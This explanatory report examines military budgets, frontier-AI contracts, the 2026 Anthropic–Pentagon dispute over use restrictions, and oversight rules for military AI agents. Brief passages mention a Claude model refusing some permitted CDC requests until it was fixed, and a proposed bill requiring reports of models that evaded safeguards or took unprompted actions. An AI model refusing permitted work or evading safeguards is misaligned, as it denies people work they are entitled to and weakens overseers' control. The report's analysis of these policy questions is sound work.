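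Public reports about classified networks contain little on this point. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reported that when the Pentagon announced agreements with several technology companies in May 2026, it was unclear when their models would be available on those networks. By September, people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, according to Michael. He compared the models' quality and speed but did not say how long any agent ran or what it could do without permission.

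The Pentagon has recently made such questions harder to answer. After President Trump ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the department renamed its AI office and redesigned the website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November the site listed only two of the office's leaders and no longer gave its current priorities. Spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. The new name also makes retained capabilities harder to trace, because a program recorded as "AI" one year may be recorded as "SI" the next.

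## What military budgets and contract awards pay for

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for a drone organization that had received $225.9 million the year before, but by early December 2026 Congress had provided almost none of the increase. Spending records are still a useful test of the forecast, because armed forces that meant to keep long-horizon agents that had no civilian customers would have to pay for them somewhere in their budgets.

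In budget documents, "autonomous" covers very different purchases. Most military drones have only narrow autonomy, such as software that holds a course or follows a target through the last part of a flight. A long-horizon agent, by contrast, plans its own steps for hours or days. Much other AI spending goes to office software or general-purpose computers.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

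The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) buys drones and the systems needed to operate them. Press reports and official documents put its fiscal 2027 request at either $54.6 billion or $53.6 billion, depending on whether they include money in the regular budget. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $53.6 billion that the Pentagon hoped to get through reconciliation and $1.0 billion in the regular budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) covers only the reconciliation money, which the Pentagon calls "mandatory".

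About 98 percent of the request therefore depended on a special law that Congress had not yet written. The regular part of the request, about 2 percent of the total, would alone have more than quadrupled the group's budget.

The Pentagon divided the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying drones for use in the air, on land and at sea | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
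| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | $4.5 billion |
| Training, exercises, personnel and upkeep | $4.3 billion |

More than half of the money would buy drones or protection against them. At an assumed average price of $50,000, the $16.9 billion would pay for more than 330,000 drones. The Pentagon wants these drones because they are cheap enough to lose, whereas the forecast is about capabilities that civilians might find too expensive or dangerous. Civilian drones also sell well, so the military would not be replacing an abandoned market.

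The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is the funding most likely to pay for something like a long-horizon agent. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken instructions into orders for a mixed group of drones. A language model could do the translating, but most small drones run out of power within hours, so their missions are short. Uncrewed ships can stay out for weeks, but steering one that long takes much less planning than breaking into an unfamiliar network.

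### How Replicator fell short

DAWG took over the work of Replicator, a program that the Pentagon announced in August 2023 and closed in late 2025. Replicator was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, to offset China's advantage in numbers, but by August 2025 the military had received hundreds. Defense One (2026) attributes the trouble to criticism in Congress over slow progress, unreliable funding and the lack of a permanent home in the Pentagon.

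The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the drones were unreliable, others were slow or expensive to build, and the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control drones from different manufacturers together. If the Pentagon has trouble coordinating a few hundred drones, it would find it hard to maintain a frontier agent without its civilian supplier.

The Replicator program disappeared from the budget, but its work continued under another name, with a budget request about 240 times as large as the previous year's funding.

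### What Congress provided

In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group, according to its *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. This matched the regular request. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee supported the same amount in their authorization bills. The Senate version would also restrict the group's funds and the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required.

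Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) noted in August that none of the spending bills relied on reconciliation, and it listed DAWG first among the biggest losers.

Senators proposed more money in November, when they drafted their own spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes "additional discretionary funding of $3 billion" for the group, spread across the military services. It is unclear from the wording whether this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, so the group's programs would get either $3 billion or $4 billion, which is 5 to 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was only a draft for a markup, the meeting where committee members amend a bill and vote on it.

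The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* explains why the committee preferred regular annual funding. Manufacturers invest when they expect orders every year, and one large payment doesn't give them that confidence. Also, almost a year after the Pentagon received more than $150 billion through reconciliation in 2025, it had obligated only half.

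The rest of DAWG's request depended on Republicans passing another reconciliation law. The administration wanted $350 billion for all of defense, but the budget plan that the House adopted in July included $60 billion. DAWG's share of the request would have used almost 90 percent of the $60 billion. The Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections, in which Republicans lost control of Congress.

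President Trump then urged senators to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took over in January (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). His own party was the main obstacle, and House Republicans said the package had no chance of passing without spending cuts to pay for it (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, said Congress had run out of time for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

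By 3 December, Senate leaders were considering a year-end package that could combine a new stopgap law with the defense authorization bill. The two parties had not settled the full-year defense budget, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Democrats were offering new money for some Pentagon needs, including munitions, in a proposal that could block funds for offensive operations against Iran.

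Meanwhile a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, as *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* (Heckman, 2026) described in September. If DAWG's $225.9 million counts as regular money, the stopgap continued it at about that yearly rate, which comes to about $45 million for the 72 days from 1 October, less than a thousandth of the request.

### Why unsteady money matters for retention

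The delay is normal. The US military has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap law or a government shutdown, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Besides blocking new programs, a stopgap prevents the Pentagon from speeding up production unless Congress makes an exception. Money from reconciliation is not renewed.

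A drone factory can usually survive a few months without a larger order. The same delay would do more harm to a frontier AI program, because the cost of staying at the frontier rises so quickly. If the Pentagon had taken over a developer whose computing costs grew about fourfold each year, as Anthropic's have, a budget frozen at last year's level would cover only about a quarter of this year's computing costs. Congress could grant an exception for a program it considered vital, but it would have to do so repeatedly. The currency claim, that a retained capability stays at the frontier, therefore depends on unusually reliable support in Congress as well as a large budget.

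Reconciliation also weakens outside control. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said in April that it gave the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds". About 70 percent of the $350 billion would have gone to defense-wide accounts under the secretary's office, with little public detail about the money's purpose. CSIS concluded that this made it harder for Congress to supervise the spending. Congress also passed the 2025 reconciliation law without the usual explanatory report, which ties each sum to a specific budget line.

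This modestly supports the claim that oversight of the military is weak, but the weakness comes from a budget procedure and would equally affect spending on barracks and missiles. Senators were also trying to correct it by moving nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular budget.

### A command for drones

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for US Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) obtained the planners' timetable and reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that they intend to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027.

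The new command would give drones the permanent home that Replicator lacked. Its planners also want "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it buy equipment and shape careers much as the Army and Navy do. A command of this type needs approval from Congress, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary* includes a provision that would permit one. The planners note that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

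The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. This is again a plan for many cheap machines. Other organizations, such as Army Cyber Command, are responsible for hacking agents.

A permanent command could still make the military more likely to keep autonomous weapons. Its officers would build their careers on these weapons, so they would have a reason to defend them in every budget, even after poor results. Permanence can also improve safety, as it did at Naval Reactors, whose directors could refuse unsafe work. The one-page timetable doesn't mention a similar power for anyone at the new command, though the planners may add one later.

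### Data centers and software for headquarters

The reconciliation request included another $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". The Pentagon wants to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with large computing centers that mostly belong to the government. One part of the plan, the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal, would pay for secure data centers at several sites and for the chips and supercomputers inside them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

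This part of the budget matters most to whether militaries keep advanced AI, because a military with its own data centers and a copy of a model's weights would not depend on the developer's servers. The Pentagon also wants a "strategic training core", so it may hope to train or adapt models itself.

The $46 billion request is large even by the standards of frontier developers. It would have covered more than a year of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon would still need researchers and training data, and more money as the chips aged. But the request shows that a government can at least consider spending on this scale, which the $200 million contract ceilings gave no reason to expect.

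The Pentagon is integrating commercial models into more of its work, and an official told DefenseScoop that the AI Arsenal's infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government. Officials didn't justify the $46 billion plan as a way to protect against civilian markets giving up AI capabilities. All of the money depended on budget reconciliation. As of September, the Congressional Research Service showed no regular budget request for the plan and no money for it in the House or Senate bills it had examined.

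The Pentagon also asked for more than $2 billion for headquarters command software and engineering support, including over $1.5 billion to give more people access to Palantir's Maven targeting software, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Most of this money would buy licenses for staff who work at screens. A license can include an AI model that Palantir has built into the product, as it did with Claude, so some spending on frontier models appears in the budget as ordinary software.

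### Contracts for frontier models

The Pentagon's direct contracts with frontier developers are small by comparison. It announced OpenAI's in June 2025 and those of Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each with a ceiling of $200 million. In July it said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions, which is closer to long-horizon agents than anything in the drone budget. However, a workflow can be as simple as software that drafts a report, files it and notifies a supervisor.

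According to the notice for OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling. The money was for prototypes expected to be completed in July 2026. If the other three contracts began the same way, the Pentagon initially committed about $8 million of the advertised $800 million. It may have added much more as use of the models grew, but the July announcement gave only ceilings.

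In May 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to bring their AI onto classified networks. These agreements are even harder to value, because permission to offer a product doesn't guarantee that anyone will order it.

Spending can also understate use. In August 2025 Google offered federal agencies its Gemini for Government package for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. At promotional prices like Google's, a military could depend heavily on a model that makes up very little of its recorded spending. It might learn the real cost only when the supplier raised the price or left the market.

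Most military programs that clearly involve agents are small, like the Army's $2.6 million Project Griffin pilot. Cyber Command requested more, $138 million for AI, but only part of that is for agents, and the Pentagon's drone request for DAWG is almost 400 times as large.

### China and Israel

China publishes a total for its defense budget but doesn't say how much goes to AI. Researchers have to work from notices in which People's Liberation Army (PLA) units invite bids or name the winners. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 procurement records from 2020. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Autonomous vehicles, including drones, made up the largest group of contracts, ahead of software for analyzing intelligence.

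More recent notices show how much the PLA depends on civilian technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two, nearly three quarters were outside the traditional defense industry. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned the AI company DeepSeek.

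DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a PLA unit can keep a copy without paying for it or telling anyone. If DeepSeek stopped releasing models, the unit could keep using an old one, and that use might never appear in procurement notices.

The notices are much less informative than American budget documents. They leave out secret purchases, and a unit that invites bids may never buy the product. Like the American documents, they show a lot of interest in drones and intelligence software. They are poor evidence about agents that work alone for days, because the 2020 contracts came before such agents existed and later notices include little information about how long a system runs without supervision.

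Israel publishes even less about particular military AI programs. One large public contract is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the government, including the military. The military's share is not public.

Most other details come from leaks. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Israel's defense ministry had paid Microsoft about $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war in Gaza. The Associated Press found the following month that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to almost 200 times its level before the war. An army can therefore greatly expand its use of commercial models without a new budget line that outsiders would notice. Civilians were also buying these products in growing numbers, so the military was sharing the civilian market rather than replacing it.

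### What classified lines could hide

The Congressional Research Service leaves classified spending out of its analysis, and the Pentagon's public documents sometimes give a total without a purpose. For example, the reconciliation request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", about 17 times Cyber Command's request for AI operations. The Pentagon says this will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" but gives no other public details, so the money could pay for hacking agents or something entirely different.

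A generous estimate of the money for long-horizon agents in the public figures is $7.5 billion. This counts all of the money for collaborative autonomy ($4.5 billion), AI-enabled deterrence ($2.4 billion), the priority projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy ($0.5 billion) and Cyber Command's AI program ($0.1 billion). By comparison, AI infrastructure and the rest of the drone request total about $95 billion. The real figure for agents is probably far lower, since much of the $7.5 billion is for other things. But the new data centers could also run agents, and secret programs could add an unknown amount.

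Public budgets and contract awards give little support to the forecast that militaries will keep advanced AI capabilities that civilian markets give up. Most of the money is for cheap machines, defenses against them and general computing, and Congress had provided very little of the planned increase. None of the public items pays a company to maintain an AI product that it has stopped selling to civilians. This is at most weak evidence against the forecast, because civilians haven't given up long-horizon agents, so militaries have no reason yet to pay to preserve them.

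If civilians gave up advanced AI capabilities and a military kept them under a secret contract, members of the congressional defense committees, who can see classified budget details, might know years before the public.

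## Contract terms and who may limit military use

Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models on two conditions, and in 2026 the Pentagon banned the company for refusing to drop them. Other suppliers took over the work. The dispute is a rare public test of whether a vendor can keep its use restrictions when it sells to a military.

### The military version of Claude

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes stop it, but Claude Gov can only record a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see these scores.

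The written terms were looser too. By January 2026 they allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon itself.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions, and it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. It did have some influence through training, which can make a model refuse a request even if the contract allows it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

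An agent that breaks into foreign networks, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, probably would not have violated either restriction. The dispute was therefore about weapons and surveillance. Anthropic had already agreed to the kind of work that gives a military the most reason to keep a long-horizon agent.

### From negotiation to ban

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most of the dates below come from the California ruling and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

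| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Hegseth orders officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the company is a "supply-chain risk" |
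| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation formal, under two separate laws |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California suspends the president's order and one designation |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington leaves the other designation in force |
| May | Eight other companies agree to put their AI on classified networks |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
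| 13 October | Anthropic asks the Washington court to hear the case again |

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He was thus considering either banning Claude as a danger to national security or forcing Anthropic to supply it because it was essential.

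The Pentagon's later conduct was just as mixed. Less than 24 hours after the ban, the military reportedly used Claude as it began operations in Iran, according to Sullivan. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Replacing Claude took at least six months. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that the work on the Maven targeting software had moved to other models months earlier. Michael expected to move the last of the classified work by the end of the month.

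### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that elected leaders and the law decide how the military fights, and that companies must not gain a veto through their terms of service. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. An unclear restriction can also cause trouble during an operation.

Michael gave two examples of that danger. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The second was that an Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic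 had done to stop the operation, and the company told the Pentagon before the ban that it did not object to this use of Claude.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, argues that uncertainty about whether a supplier will interfere does harm even if the supplier never does, because a commander who doubts that a tool will work has to plan without it.

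Michael also thought the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever one thought of Anthropic. Any developer can fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with an inferior tool.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, and that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

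The argument about reliability is stronger than the one about surveillance, because a developer knows how its model fails and the objection would no longer apply once the model improved. Under the surveillance argument, a company would fill a gap in the law, which is normally Congress's job. Anthropic can answer that no company has to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong.

The Pentagon's principle justifies buying from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon had to go further. Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In the California case, the government replied that Claude could still enter military systems through subcontractors, but the judge noted that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

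### Two laws and two rulings

Both laws that Hegseth used are meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but they define the risk differently. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to disrupt it or deny its use.

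Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, ruled that Anthropic did not fit the older definition. The company had stated its terms openly, and nothing suggested that it would secretly sabotage its own model. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. She also wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

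The Washington ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned the 2018 law. The majority emphasized the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It held that a supplier's motive did not matter, so even a well-intentioned supplier could "manipulate" a product in this way. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

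The two courts agreed more than the results suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The courts disagreed mainly about why the government acted. The Washington judges were also more reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon in wartime. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed one company's financial loss against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

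Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the Washington case. She thought Congress wrote the law to counter deception and never meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group, raises the same concern as Henderson, that the ruling could turn a defense against spies into a way to pressure suppliers.

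The majority's worry was reasonable, because a model that refuses an order could ruin an operation. But developers train nearly every commercial model to refuse some requests. If trained refusals are enough to make a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company, and companies would know this when they negotiated.

In its October petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.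 Until a court decides otherwise, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Eight companies signed agreements with the Pentagon in May: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that they agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon wanted this from all eight, but individual contracts can contain further terms.

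OpenAI has published the most about its terms. It announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and then released parts of the contract. These allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to have them direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep control of its safety filters, run the models only in the cloud and involve staff with security clearances.

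Anthropic's restriction on weapons was stricter as written, because it applied whether or not the law required human control. OpenAI's restriction has no effect on a weapon that Pentagon policy allows to act alone. OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. OpenAI's filters also give it a practical means of control that Anthropic did not have over Claude Gov. Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

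xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work in February, before the ban. Google had promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise from its public principles in February 2025. A company can therefore change its own published limits even without pressure from a customer.

Under a term like "lawful operational use", the Pentagon's own lawyers normally decide what a supplier's model may do. For example, US agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. If the lawyers consider such purchases legal, an AI agent could combine millions of records into a detailed picture of where people go, and the contract term would not stop it. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance might have stopped it, but only if the Pentagon had agreed that this was mass surveillance.

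The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, but it sets no maximum error rate for software. A military lawyer could therefore approve a weapons system that its developer considers too unreliable. The lawyer could also refuse, as military lawyers do block operations. Either way, the supplier would usually have no say in the decision and might never learn of it.

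A "lawful use" term has one democratic advantage. If Congress passed a stricter law on surveillance or autonomous weapons, the new limit would apply to every supplier at once, without renegotiation. A restriction in one company's contract no longer protects people once the Pentagon buys from another company instead.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose who can access their models' weights and report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report worrying behavior once they knew it was serious. This would help the Pentagon judge a long-horizon agent, but the information would go only from the supplier to the military, so neither the supplier nor the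 public would learn from it how the military used the agent.

### How a withheld capability could reach a military

Claude Gov shows that a developer can sell a military something it doesn't sell to everyone else. Suppose a developer decided that agents running for days without supervision were too dangerous for the public. Without building a new model, it could remove that function from its commercial product and keep it in a government version, with looser terms and safeguards that only record what happens. The military would have a capability that civilians had lost, and perhaps only people who had seen the contract would know.

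Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026. The California ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, began using it around the same time. The Pentagon was then removing Anthropic's other models. Selected civilian companies also had Mythos Preview, so this was not a case of the military keeping a capability that civilian markets gave up. But it shows that a developer's safety policy can keep a model from the public while a defense agency gets it.

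An "any lawful use" term governs the use of products a company agrees to supply, so it would not by itself force a developer to hand over a withdrawn capability. A developer that thought an agent too dangerous for anyone to use could decline to offer it. The Pentagon could then look for another supplier, offer more money or turn to the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but didn't, so the dispute did not settle whether the act could force a company to remove safeguards or train a model it objected to.

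The Washington ruling could lead some suppliers to drop their restrictions to avoid being treated as Anthropic was, which would make it easier for the military to get capabilities withheld from civilians. Other suppliers may decide that defense work isn't worth the risk. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning.

A company's ability to refuse the Pentagon's terms also depends on its other customers. Anthropic feared that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but civilian customers still provided most of its income. If civilians stopped buying a capability and the Pentagon became the main buyer, the developer would find it much harder to refuse. Civilian withdrawal could therefore weaken one of the few outside checks on military use. That check was already limited, since Anthropic could not see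 how the Pentagon used Claude.

### Updates need a willing developer

Anthropic can't alter or shut down a Claude model once it is deployed. Because the company can't patch the model like ordinary software, it has to train a full replacement to improve it, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers then test.

The two courts drew different conclusions about this problem. Lin thought the testing gave the Pentagon a chance to catch a sabotaged model before using it. The Washington majority thought each new version gave Anthropic another chance to shape Claude's behavior, and that the Pentagon couldn't avoid the risk by keeping an old one. In words that Bot Mutiny quotes, the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

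A military could therefore keep running a model after its developer withdrew it, although the license might forbid this. It would still need the developer's help to get the next model.

Michael's answer was to buy from several suppliers. This worked in 2026 because several companies were developing frontier models and only one had fallen out with the Pentagon. It would work less well if a new law or rising liability made all the developers give up the same capability. They could all stop improving it, and the Pentagon would have no other supplier to turn to.

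### Other countries and secret terms

Anthropic's dispute is a single, unusual case. The company has made safety central to its identity, and the president publicly attacked it as "radical left". A quieter supplier might have reached a compromise privately. Claude was also one of several models good enough for the work, so the case doesn't show what the Pentagon would accept from a supplier it couldn't replace.

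Other governments have different relationships with their suppliers. DeepSeek can't stop a Chinese military unit from running a copy of one of its open models. Chinese law also requires companies to support state intelligence work, and a supplier that objected would have little chance of winning in court. In Israel, by contrast, a foreign supplier, Microsoft, enforced its terms in September 2025. It cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this because the unit was using its cloud, but it could not have cut off a model running on the unit's own computers.

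Secret terms could make American limits on military AI stricter or looser than they appear. Sullivan notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy, which introduced the "any lawful use" rule, has classified annexes about special initiatives. A classified contract could require human approval for each attack, or it could provide a model without some of the public version's safeguards. Outsiders would see the same words, "lawful operational use", in either case.

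## Rules, outside review and incentives inside defense organizations

When a contract allows every lawful use, the Pentagon's own rules set the limits on an AI agent, and most of the people who enforce them work for the Pentagon. On paper, these rules are more extensive than those for an American company, which can let an agent run for a week on its own network without anyone's permission. But a company can expect lawsuits and questions from regulators if its agent hurts somebody, while the law shields the armed forces from most such consequences.

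The table compares two owners of the same agent, which works through computer networks for days without supervision.

| Check | Civilian company | US armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU AI Act in Europe, some state AI laws, ordinary civil and criminal law | Law of armed conflict and US statutes, with exemptions from most civilian AI rules |
| Testing before use | Mostly the company's own choice in the United States | A test plan for software programs, and senior review for autonomous weapons |
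| Outside evaluators | Those the developer invites | Government bodies such as GAO, which can see secret programs |
| Incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents to EU and California authorities | Internal reports, with a department-wide system for AI still a proposal |
| Liability | Victims can sue | Victims of combat or of harm abroad usually can't |
| Courts and press | Trials and company filings are mostly public | Secrecy limits both, though lawsuits and leaks reveal some records |

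The military has more rules about preparation but faces fewer consequences after a failure. Whether its oversight is weaker overall depends on how well the preparation works when nobody outside the military can punish a failure.

### Exemptions for defense

The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Its preamble gives two reasons: EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law already governs military operations.

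The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so a product for both armies and businesses stays under the act, as does a military system that the police start using. The act also requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. An army that buys the same model as European businesses benefits indirectly from these checks. If businesses gave up the model and only armies still bought it, much of this protection could disappear, even if no army changed its conduct.

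The United States has no comparable federal law for companies, but it has rules for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued one memo on using AI and another on buying it. The first requires agencies to test AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and keep people in charge where its output could seriously affect someone's rights or safety. Neither memo applies to AI that is part of a national security system. By statute, this category includes systems for intelligence, commanding forces and weapons, but not systems for routine business such as payroll and logistics.

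An Army agent that orders spare parts would probably have to meet the civilian rules, while one that breaks into foreign networks would be exempt. The exemption mostly covers work whose failures hurt people outside the military, where the military has the least reason of its own to be careful.

The Biden administration introduced separate rules for national security AI in October 2024. Toh and Ayoub (2026) called these rules inadequate and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them further. Their report, *The Business of Military AI*, was written for the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for civil liberties.

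State law offers little help. A California law in force since January 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

Militaries and companies differ even more in their liability. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but not over wartime combat or injuries in foreign countries. Courts also protect contractors that built a product to the government's detailed specifications. If an Army AI agent deleted a foreign hospital's records by mistake, the hospital would have almost no chance in an American court, but it could at least try to sue a company whose agent did the same.

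### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, concerns weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", in the wording of a bill before the U.S. Congress. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

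The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person need not approve each shot. The military has to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions. A group of senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews if the military need is urgent.

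*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that the directive's phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition. Two officials could therefore follow the directive in good faith and approve very different weapons.

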